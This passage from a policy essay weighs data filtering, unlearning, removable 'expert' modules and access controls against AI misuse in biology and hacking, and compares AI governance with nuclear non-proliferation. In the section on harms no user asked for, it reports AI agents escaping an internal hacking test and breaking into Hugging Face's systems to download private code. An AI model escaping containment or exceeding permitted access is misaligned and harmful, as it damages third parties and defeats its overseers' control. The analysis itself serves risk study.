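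Most of the effect came from a single family, the retroviruses, which includes HIV, so the separation is less clean than it looks. For some other families, filtering made almost no difference to the predictions about mutations. A modest amount of retraining on the missing proteins restored what the models had lost. Filtering also makes the models less useful to researchers developing vaccines and antiviral drugs, who need to understand viral proteins too.

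O'Brien and colleagues found filtering fairly durable and Maiwald and colleagues did not, but their findings may be compatible. Retraining a model to restore what filtering removed requires the missing information, and O'Brien and colleagues expect good data on truly dangerous biology to be expensive and hard to compile. Filtering therefore probably lasts longest when the information is also rare outside the training data.

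The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judges filtering training data more effective against broad domains of knowledge than against narrower behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because a precise scientific fact comes from a small share of the training documents, so a model trained without them can't state it. Rudeness, or a willingness to help with a crime, doesn't depend on any particular document. Hacking skill fits neither description well, because it requires some facts but also draws on everything a model has learned about how programs work.

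### Removing knowledge from a finished model

Filtering comes too late for a model that is already trained. The alternative is unlearning, which adjusts the model's weights to remove a particular kind of knowledge. One common method scrambles the model's internal response to hazardous text while changing its response to other text as little as possible.

Unlearning can also damage harmless knowledge. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) calls this "concept bleeding" and explains that the hazardous and harmless parts of a science share vocabulary and ways of reasoning. Removed knowledge also tends to come back. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) used the method just described to reduce one model's score on the biology quiz from 83% to 44%. After further ordinary training that excluded life-science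 material, the score rose to 78%.

Jin and colleagues tried to avoid both problems by moving the hazardous knowledge to a part of the model that they could cut out. They used "mixture of experts" models, which contain many small networks called experts. For each token, a component called the router chooses which few experts to use. The procedure had four main steps:

1. They added eight new experts to each layer of the model, copied from the existing experts that hazardous text used more often than ordinary text did, by the widest margin.
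2. They trained the model on both hazardous and ordinary text, but let hazardous text change only the new experts and ordinary text change only the old ones.
3. They trained the router to send hazardous text to the new experts and ordinary text to the old ones.
4. They cut out the new experts and used a light form of unlearning on what remained.

A developer can leave the new experts out of the public version and put them back for approved users. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) had already produced two versions from one training run, but its method required training from scratch, and its models had at most 254 million weights. Jin and colleagues started from finished open-weight models about a hundred times that size.

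The table compares the public version with the original model after both received the same further training. Random guessing would score about 25% on either test.

| Subject removed | Model | Hazard quiz: original | Hazard quiz: public | General test: original | General test: public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Qwen3.5 | 84.0% | 42.8% | 82.2% | 78.7% |
| Biology | Intern-S2 | 84.5% | 55.0% | 84.8% | 82.5% |
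| Biology | Gemma 4 | 78.8% | 41.3% | 74.9% | 70.5% |
| Hacking | Qwen3.5 | 55.3% | 27.3% | 82.2% | 81.3% |
| Hacking | Intern-S2 | 59.1% | 29.8% | 84.8% | 84.0% |
| Hacking | Gemma 4 | 51.1% | 34.0% | 74.9% | 73.3% |

Removing biology lowered the models' scores on the general test by 2 to 4.5 percentage points, mostly in related subjects. In Jin and colleagues' analysis of the models before the further training, biology and health made up 15% of the general questions but accounted for 57% to 75% of the decline. A medical student would probably notice the difference, but a lawyer might not. The removal was also incomplete, since all three public models still scored well above chance on hazardous biology.

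At first sight, the hacking results are even better. The quiz scores fell close to chance in two of the three models, and the general scores fell by less than two points. If hacking were inseparable from general ability, we would expect the general scores to fall much more.

But the hacking quiz tests knowledge, and Saebo and colleagues call it a multiple-choice proxy for knowledge risk, not a test of what a model can do. A model might forget the names of attack techniques and still be able to read a program, notice that it doesn't check the length of an input, and work out the consequences. The general tests covered school and university subjects, common sense, arithmetic and following instructions, but none asked the model to write or repair software. Jin and colleagues have therefore shown that a model can lose facts about hacking with little effect on its general test scores, but not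 that it can lose the skill of hacking and remain a good programmer.

Researchers could find out by giving the public version the tasks from *CyberDualEval* and a set of ordinary programming tasks. If it failed to write attacks but still programmed well, hacking would be much easier to separate from programming than Anthropic's account suggests. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as unresolved the closely related question of whether data filtering can limit offensive hacking without harming defensive security.

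### Whether the knowledge helps a beginner

These biology studies measured what models know, not how much they would help someone in a laboratory. In February 2026 Hong and colleagues reported a randomised trial in which 153 participants attempted a series of laboratory tasks either with AI models or with only the internet. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the series, compared with 6.6% of those without it.

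If the two groups were almost equal in size, this was about four successes against five. A rough 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from about 0.2 to 2.8, so the result is consistent with AI greatly reducing people's chances of success or nearly tripling them. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and later ones may help more.

The result is still a reason not to treat a high quiz score as evidence of a weapon. These beginners may have struggled with handling cells and equipment, which filtering would not affect. If so, removing facts about pathogens from a model would prevent less harm than one would expect from the quiz scores. It might still be worthwhile because it costs little. A trained biologist who needs only one missing fact is a different case, and this trial provides very little evidence about it.

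### Restricting who can use the skill

Access controls can work even when the harmful and useful skills are exactly the same, which matters a great deal for hacking. A bank's security team and a gang of thieves may both want a working exploit, but the AI developer can check who they are.

Anthropic took this approach with Mythos Preview. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (2026), Cheng, Lucas and colleagues say that the model's ability to write exploits was one of the main reasons Anthropic gave it first to the partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for repairing important software. The company has since sold models in two versions with different safeguards, most recently Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic writes that breaking the safeguards on the earlier pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, is "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". The company was judging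 its own product, though its assessment included tests by outsiders.

OpenAI has done something similar with GPT-6 Astra, which it began to release in September 2026. It says the public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and it limits the full cyber functions to a small group of testers. Developers can go further with the expert-removal method by giving the public a model without the hazardous experts. Someone who got past that model's refusals would then have access to fewer dangerous capabilities.

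The main drawback of restricted access is that somebody has to decide who counts as a defender. Large technology companies are easy to approve, but a volunteer who maintains a widely used program is harder to check, and a company under attack may not have time to apply. If small defenders have to wait for access while criminals use open-weight models, the restriction could temporarily leave those defenders worse off relative to attackers.

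Access controls also work only until a similar model is available without them. The AI Security Institute has estimated that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks. Mythos Preview was announced on 7 April 2026, so by that estimate an open-weight model would have caught up with it between early August and early November.

That simple calculation may be too pessimistic, because Mythos Preview was unusually good for its time. If closed models would normally have reached its level seven months later, and open-weight models trail that normal trend by four to seven months, the gap would be 11 to 14 months, ending between March and June 2027. Using Epoch AI's full range of 3 to 13 months widens the estimate to 7 to 20 months. These estimates assume that open-weight developers keep their usual pace. They could catch up sooner if the jump came mainly from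 targeted training that they can copy.

The open-weight models that Saebo and colleagues tested in November could already write many attacks. They had the highest success rates on both safe and risky requests, partly because they refused so few. But the tests used known vulnerabilities, and models asked to write an attack received a description of the flaw. Finding an unknown flaw in a heavily checked program is much harder, so the results don't mean that these models had caught up with Mythos Preview.

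A delay of several months can still be valuable if defenders use it well. Once a company has repaired a flaw and its customers have installed the update, no later attacker can exploit that flaw, whatever model they have. By April, however, developers had fully repaired fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found. The number of repairs completed during the delay matters more than its length. The same delay would probably help less in biology, where protecting people against a new pathogen means developing, making and distributing a vaccine.

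### Which capabilities look separable

Much of the difference between biology and hacking comes from how a model could acquire the dangerous ability without reading about it. Suppose a laboratory found by experiment that a certain change makes a virus spread more easily. A brilliant biologist who had never heard of the experiment could guess at the change, but would usually need a laboratory to confirm it. But a good programmer who had never studied hacking could find a flaw by reading a program's code, write an attack and test it on the same computer.

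Developers have a reasonable chance of keeping many of the facts critical to biological weapons out of a model while leaving it useful for nearly everything else, though it would probably lose some ability in related subjects. Nobody has publicly shown that this works on a model as capable as the leading ones, and if the weights are open, it would be more likely to delay a determined group than to stop it. The approach is less promising for models trained on biological sequences, because removing the dangerous data would also make them less useful for studying viruses.

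Developers can probably remove facts about hacking from a model, but not most of the skill. A model that can write complicated software, understand other people's code and work alone for hours already has most of what an attacker needs. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) update on safeguards, strong coding ability is highly valuable to legitimate users, and limiting it conflicts with what developers want to sell. Developers therefore have to rely mainly on refusals and access controls, and both are weak once comparable open-weight models are available.

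Withholding facts could also become less effective as models' reasoning skills improve. A model that reasons well enough about ordinary biology might work out some of the facts that its developer left out, much as a programmer can work out an attack. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* treats it as an open question whether dangerous capabilities can emerge from harmless training data. Rathi and Radford instead found that filtering became more effective as models grew, but their largest model had 1.8 billion weights, and they tested recall more than reasoning. To learn which effect is stronger in a leading model, a developer would have to filter its training data and then test whether the model could reconstruct the missing facts.

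## Whether the nuclear case supports broad suspicion of general-purpose AI

A government that wants a bomb from its civilian nuclear programme has to build something or divert something. A hacker who wants an attack from a general-purpose AI model only has to type a different request. Someone who thinks the material link justified distrust of nuclear power could therefore argue that AI deserves even more:

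1. Dangerous capabilities come with general ones.
2. Nobody can reliably remove the dangerous capabilities or fence them off.
3. The possible harm is severe.
4. Distrusting all general-purpose AI would reduce the harm at an acceptable cost.

The case for broad suspicion depends on all four premises. The first three alone would equally support distrust of only a few models, or of a few uses of them.

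Scholars often compare AI with nuclear technology, but few use the comparison to argue for broad suspicion of general-purpose AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look for lessons about AI in nuclear history. Some study the 1940s, when scientists and officials first tried to control fission. Others borrow ideas about deterrence, propose an agency like the IAEA, or look to power-station safety for ways to regulate AI developers. Hatz concludes that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because it gives researchers a vocabulary for rivalry between states and examples of failed policies, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss.

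She included only works that set out to learn from nuclear history, so her review can't show how many scholars find the comparison apt. The uses she describes also require less similarity between AI and nuclear technology than the four premises do. One can learn from the failure of the Baruch Plan without believing that AI resembles uranium. But any justification for distrusting nuclear technology carries over to AI only if the two are alike in how much danger they add, how much of that danger suspicion can avert, and what people lose because of the suspicion.

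### The same weights for good and bad uses

Diverting nuclear material usually leaves evidence. Iran's uranium at 60% was suspicious before anyone knew what Iran meant to do with it, because its power station couldn't use it. AI has no equivalent step. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, observe that a system which helps scientists make new drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin, and that no special "mode" separates the two. (They overstate the contrast when they write that reprocessing has no peaceful purpose, since countries also use it to recycle plutonium as fuel.)

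*The Tragedy of Productivity* concludes that no agreement could restrict military AI and permit civilian AI, since every company would call its research civilian. Calling research civilian would defeat a rule based on purpose, as India's "peaceful" nuclear explosion did in 1974, but it wouldn't defeat a rule based on what a system can do. The State Department had tried to define nuclear explosives by what they can do in 1970.

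The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept something close to the first premise, but their reasons suggest that it would also justify suspicion of ordinary computers. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they describe an attacker who uses AI to trick a company's employee into handing over a password. The AI searches social media, chooses a target and writes a persuasive email. Marketing departments do all of these things, and only the attacker's overall plan makes them harmful. Narayanan and Kapoor compare building a model that nobody can misuse to building a computer that nobody can misuse.

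Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University and Michael Horowitz of the University of Pennsylvania make a similar point in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). They write that a country with more physics PhDs could also get weapons of mass destruction more easily, yet nobody regulates advanced degrees as if they were weapons.

So inseparability can't be enough to justify suspicion, or it would justify suspicion of computers and universities. But a capable model may add much more danger than a degree does. A doctorate takes years and produces one physicist, who has a career to lose, while a developer can run thousands of copies of a trained model for thousands of strangers. How much danger this adds depends on whether those strangers could have done the same harm without the model, which varies with the model and the subject.

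The strength of the first premise also depends on what the stranger has to do next. A person who wants to release a pathogen still has to obtain materials and equipment, and Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defences at that stage. Screening orders for synthetic DNA is the closest thing in biology to watching for diverted plutonium. The premise is strongest for hacking, which has no such bottleneck.

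### Chips compared with uranium

Kahn and Horowitz dispute the second half of the nuclear comparison, the idea that governments could restrict access to AI. Plutonium and enriched uranium are scarce, so a group of exporting countries can keep them from everyone else. They argue that AI has no input that can be controlled this way. Computing power comes closest, but they point to reports of large-scale smuggling of advanced Nvidia chips into China and to better algorithms that need less computing.

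If they are right, the objection supports the premise that nobody can contain dangerous AI, but it also means that suspicion would avert less harm.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, take the opposite view. The three are an AI safety researcher, a former chief executive of Google and the founder of the data company Scale AI. They want governments to treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium, mainly to keep them from terrorists and small pariah states. Their plan has several parts:

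- **Chips.** Sellers would need a licence that identifies the chips and the buyer. Officials would visit data centres, and chips could estimate their own location and switch themselves off in the wrong country.
- **Weights.** Developers would protect model weights from terrorists and disloyal employees. Hendrycks and colleagues think that keeping them from a rival superpower is implausible.
- **Releases.** Governments would agree to ban the release of weights for any model as skilled as an expert virologist.
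- **Users.** Developers would check the identity of people who need dangerous functions, such as virologists, and cut off those who misuse them.

Hendrycks and colleagues support the focus on chips by citing a correlation of over 95% between the computing power that goes into a model and its scores on standard tests. This is good evidence that a group without chips can't train a leading model, but weak evidence that it can't use one, because running a finished model takes far less computing than training it. Hatz notes that even Sastry and colleagues, who favour controls on computing power, accept that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material and that released weights have no direct nuclear parallel.

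Recent events suggest that chips are harder to control than uranium, but not impossible to control. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in November 2026 that tighter American rules on renting chips in Asia had allegedly delayed releases by Zhipu, a Chinese developer. Chinese models, many of them open-weight, had been three to six months behind the leading ones and might fall nine months behind. The controls don't fully explain the slowdown, because American developers had also made it harder to train rival models on their models' answers.

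A delay of a few months is more than one would expect if chips couldn't be kept from anyone. But without Canada's reactor, India would probably have got the bomb four to twelve years later, and even the longest delay reported for an AI control is much shorter than that.

Some developers have begun to restrict their models' hacking abilities without waiting for a treaty. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive skills of recent models, and that Alibaba released its latest Qwen model without the weights. In October, China's commerce ministry had proposed banning exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks.

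This is the best reason to doubt the second premise, because these companies make some of the most popular open-weight models. But the report gives no measurements of how much skill the models lost or how easily a user could train it back. Older models also remain available. Ding and Anderson mention that the security company CrowdStrike found hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries.

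The premise is much less convincing for closed models, because the supplier can cut off access, as it can with imported reactor fuel. The United States had leverage over Taiwan because it could stop supplying fuel, and an AI developer can likewise suspend a customer who starts planning attacks. The developer can't cut off someone who has downloaded a model's weights.

### How severe the harm could be

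A country's first nuclear bomb changes its position in the world, even if the design is outdated. Kahn and Horowitz argue that no single advance in AI has this effect, because a slightly better model brings only a slightly larger advantage. They allow that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, might be an exception, but they consider the idea ambiguous and unproven.

Harm can increase suddenly even when a capability improves gradually. Instructions for making a pathogen may be useless when they are 90% complete, but complete instructions might start an epidemic. Gradual progress does, however, affect how much a delay helps. Preventing a country's first bomb prevents most of the nuclear danger from that country, while delaying a dangerous AI model by six months prevents six months of danger and gives defenders time to fix vulnerabilities.

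Narayanan and Kapoor object to putting any number on these dangers. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, but nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes, and forecasters' guesses often differ by orders of magnitude. This is a serious problem for anyone who claims to know that broad suspicion passes the test, and equally for anyone who claims to know that it fails.

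Their scepticism is also narrower than it first appears. They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developer never intended, a speculative risk because it may turn out to be zero. They don't call deliberate misuse speculative, and they write that the risk of bioweapons "is real", but they dispute that restricting AI is the right response.

The claim that AI could cause severe harm is therefore easier to defend than the claim that it already has. Governments built nuclear safeguards after Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown what a nuclear bomb does, and AI has caused no comparable disaster. But the absence of a disaster doesn't prove that developers' precautions are needless, because those precautions may have prevented one. Miller's self-defeating prophecy makes the nuclear record hard to interpret for the same reason.

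### From suspect states to suspect users

Suspicion of civilian nuclear power concerned a few dozen governments, each with a history, a foreign policy and facilities that satellites could photograph. With general-purpose AI, the potential suspects also include millions of ordinary users, so it is much harder to decide whom to suspect.

Suppose that 100 million people use a model and one in a million of them, or 100 people, wants to attack a hospital's computers. A monitoring program that catches 99% of the attackers and wrongly flags one in a thousand other users would flag 99 attackers and about 100,000 innocent people. The developer couldn't suspend them all on that evidence, and its staff would struggle to investigate them.

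Screening produces fewer false alarms if the developer checks only people who ask for the most dangerous functions. If 20,000 people apply to use the model's full hacking skills and 50 of them are attackers, the same error rates would flag about 50 attackers and 20 innocent people. Real attackers would probably be better at hiding than this assumes, but checking who gets access to a dangerous function may still be more practical than looking for bad users in the whole population.

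AI systems can also do harm that no user asked for. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from an internal test of their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face's systems. *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test and that the agents downloaded four private collections of code. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and told Hugging Face the next day.

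METR, an AI research institute, investigated independently and found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The agents were trying to get past a common hacking evaluation.

The breach at Hugging Face was serious, but it differed from the link between civilian nuclear power and weapons. India put plutonium from a civilian reactor into an explosive. At Hugging Face, no government or criminal gained a weapon, and no customer turned a civilian product to military use. OpenAI was deliberately testing a dangerous skill and failed to contain the agents that had it, which is more like a virus escaping from a laboratory that studies it.

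Narayanan and Kapoor think nuclear power stations, rather than nuclear bombs, are the right comparison for AI accidents. They reason that accidents happen mainly in the country that failed to regulate AI properly, so governments have little reason to compete by neglecting safety. The July incident fits this reasoning only partly, because agents that escape onto the internet can break into a company in any country.

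The incident makes unauthorised action by capable agents look more likely, though it caused limited damage. It also shows that nuclear-style controls could miss this kind of harm. Chip licences and customer identity checks would not have prevented any of the damage, because OpenAI owned the agents and was entitled to its computing power. Better isolation and faster detection might have prevented some of it.

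### The cost of distrusting everything

The fourth premise is the weakest, mainly because of the same generality that makes the first premise plausible. Kahn and Horowitz note that nuclear power provides less than 10% of the world's energy, and a country that rejects it can make electricity in other ways. A country that rejected general-purpose AI would lose a tool for programming, translation, research and office work. Generality makes the danger harder to isolate, but it also increases the benefits lost (*B* in the earlier test) when people distrust every use.

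If businesses adopt AI slowly, as Narayanan and Kapoor themselves expect, this objection is slightly weaker, because the benefits that people would lose this year are smaller than AI's promoters suggest. But broad suspicion tends to last, as it did with nuclear power, and a country that kept it for 20 years would lose much more.

They also think restricting AI could increase the danger. If only a few companies may offer capable models, many other businesses will depend on the same ones, and a single flaw could expose them all. Defenders would lose tools for finding flaws in their own systems, while a determined attacker could still train or steal a model. Instead of restrictions, they prefer resilience, which means strengthening what an attacker might target, such as hospital computers and the screening of DNA orders.

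Narayanan and Kapoor return to the question in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson argues that AI isn't a normal technology, because it can gain dangerous abilities that even its developers didn't expect, and that this justifies extraordinary restrictions on what companies may sell. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that nuclear non-proliferation took decades of diplomacy, inspections and even military confrontation, and was enforceable only because bombs need enriched uranium. They expect that, without a similar bottleneck for AI, governments will keep demanding stricter controls on models, research and perhaps the movement of researchers.

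A closer precedent is encryption software, which the US government once restricted from export because criminals could use it to hide their messages. Courts and officials eventually undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. This history shows better than uranium does what is lost when useful software is distrusted. It is a poor guide to how severe the harm from AI could be, though, because encryption hides what criminals are doing but doesn't carry out an attack for them.

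Narayanan and Kapoor also compare AI with automated tools that have long found software flaws faster than people can. These tools are free to download and came to be used mainly for defense. This is encouraging, but the older tools didn't plan and carry out a whole attack on a company's network, as Claude Mythos Preview did in a simulation.

Resilience requires many agencies, companies and local services to act, which its supporters admit is a drawback. Narayanan and Kapoor write that the American government isn't well known for competence at coordinating such work. A sound national strategy doesn't help a hospital that can't afford to replace its old computers. A government can impose a restriction on one developer sooner, though it may be a cruder measure.

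The two sides agree more than they appear to. Hendrycks and colleagues call non-proliferation a temporary measure that gives governments time to protect infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run. They disagree mainly about whether governments would use the extra time to make these preparations or treat the restriction as a reason to put them off.

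Neither side defends broad suspicion. Hendrycks and colleagues take the nuclear comparison further than most, but their proposals support targeted suspicion, although the target is large. They want businesses and armies to adopt AI quickly, doubt that traditional licensing of models would work, and prefer to make developers partly liable for catastrophic misuse. They support inspections partly so that rival governments can tell a dangerous project from a data centre that runs everyday services.

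One reason to be cautious about restricting AI is that the companies warning about it may profit from the restrictions. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute says that many of the warnings are sincere, but large American developers are vulnerable to cheaper open-weight competitors. A rule against open weights would help those developers whether or not it made anyone safer. This doesn't make the warnings false, just as the origin of a fear doesn't make it false, but it is a good reason for someone other than the developers to decide what to restrict.

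### Four AI systems under the same test

The test for justified suspicion gives very different results for different kinds of AI. Nobody knows the probability of serious harm, so the table shows how many expected deaths a year a system would have to cause for a particular measure to be worthwhile. This threshold, in the last column, is the benefits lost divided by the share averted. The figures for both are invented, and benefits are again in equivalent lives.

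| System | Measure | Benefits lost per year | Share of harm averted | Expected deaths needed per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical-image classifier | Withdraw it from hospitals | 100 | 0% | No number is enough |
| Older chatbot | Withdraw it | 20 | 1% | 2,000 |
| Open-weight model near the frontier | Delay the release of its weights | 10 | 20% | 50 |
| Frontier agent with strong cyber skill | Isolate it in tests and check who uses its hacking functions | 5 | 50% | 10 |

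A medical-image classifier looks for tumours in scans and can do nothing else. It isn't general-purpose AI, but distrust of everything called AI would discourage hospitals from using it. They should check its accuracy because it may miss tumours, but it can't help anyone carry out an attack. Withdrawing it because of what other systems can do would be like closing an X-ray department because of nuclear weapons.

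**The older chatbot** might help somebody write a fraudulent email, but withdrawing it would prevent little harm because the fraudster could download a better model for free. The 1% figure depends on better models being freely available, not on the chatbot's age. A model that could find flaws nobody else's model could would still be dangerous after five years.

The open-weight model is the hardest case. Fifty expected deaths a year is equivalent to a 1-in-200 yearly chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people, and reasonable people could disagree about whether a given model adds that much risk. If another developer is about to release something similar, delay might avert only 5% of the harm, and the number of expected deaths needed to justify it would rise to 200 a year. But when the evidence is poor, there is still a case for testing first, because a mistaken delay lasts a few months and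 a mistaken release can't be reversed.

**The frontier agent** passes most easily. A 1-in-1,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 10,000 people amounts to ten expected deaths a year. The measure sacrifices few benefits because approved defenders keep access to the agent's full skills and everyone else keeps an ordinary assistant. It also covers a customer who misuses the agent and an agent that escapes from a test.

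Someone who distrusted all four systems equally would also withdraw the classifier and the chatbot, which would lose benefits worth another 120 lives a year and avert almost no additional harm. Different invented figures would move the thresholds, but it would be difficult to choose figures that justified as much suspicion of the classifier as of the agent.

### Looking for AI's enrichment plants

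In the nuclear case, officials could concentrate on enrichment and reprocessing plants. With AI, they can concentrate on the riskier systems only if they can find features that distinguish those systems from the rest and that outsiders can check.

| Feature | What an outsider could check | Where it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | Chips and data-centre records | Better algorithms let smaller models catch up |
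| Tested dangerous skill | Whether the model can complete realistic attacks or solve expert virology problems | Tests can miss skills and soon go out of date |
| Open weights | Whether anyone can download the model | Most open models may be harmless |
| Freedom to act | Internet access, tools and how often a person has to approve an action | Users can add tools later |
| A large developer | The company's spending | Small teams can retrain a downloaded model |

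Computing power is the easiest to measure, much as inspectors can count centrifuges. But it indicates a model's general capability, not its specific abilities. A threshold based only on computing power would treat a model trained mainly for translation the same as one trained mainly for hacking.

A model's tested skill at dangerous tasks, such as hacking, is the closest equivalent to uranium enrichment as a warning sign, because it shows the danger directly. Inspectors can recognise an enrichment plant before it has made any weapon material, but a developer may not discover a model's hacking skill until after training. The developer therefore has to test the model before release, and preferably at intervals during training. Outsiders also need access to the model, because a company that wants to sell it has a reason to stop testing early.

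A dangerous skill matters more when the weights are open or the system can act without approval. A workable rule is to be most suspicious of a system that has shown a dangerous skill and that its developer can't withdraw or doesn't closely supervise. It would cover the open-weight model if it failed its tests and the frontier agent if it had broad internet access. It would leave out the classifier and the older chatbot.

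A rule that applies only from release would have missed the July incident, because the research model mainly responsible was for OpenAI's internal use. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large AI developers instead of particular models or uses. Such a law could require a company to isolate its experiments as well as its products, much as the United States demands safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear facilities. But such a law wouldn't reach someone who retrains downloaded weights at home, so it can't replace checks before release.

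Developers could also make dangerous systems easier to recognise. Hatz cites a study in which Hickey concludes from a treaty on nuclear missiles that inspectors must be able to tell permitted systems from forbidden ones. Selling a public model without advanced hacking skills and a separate model with them for approved defenders would help, provided that the public model lacks those skills and doesn't merely refuse to use them.

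All of this depends on tests finding dangerous skills before release. If developers regularly discovered such skills only months after release, officials would be like a supplier that can't tell the three dangerous countries from the other 47. They would have a much stronger case for restricting every model near the frontier, including many that later turned out to be harmless, but they would still have no reason to remove the classifier from the hospital.
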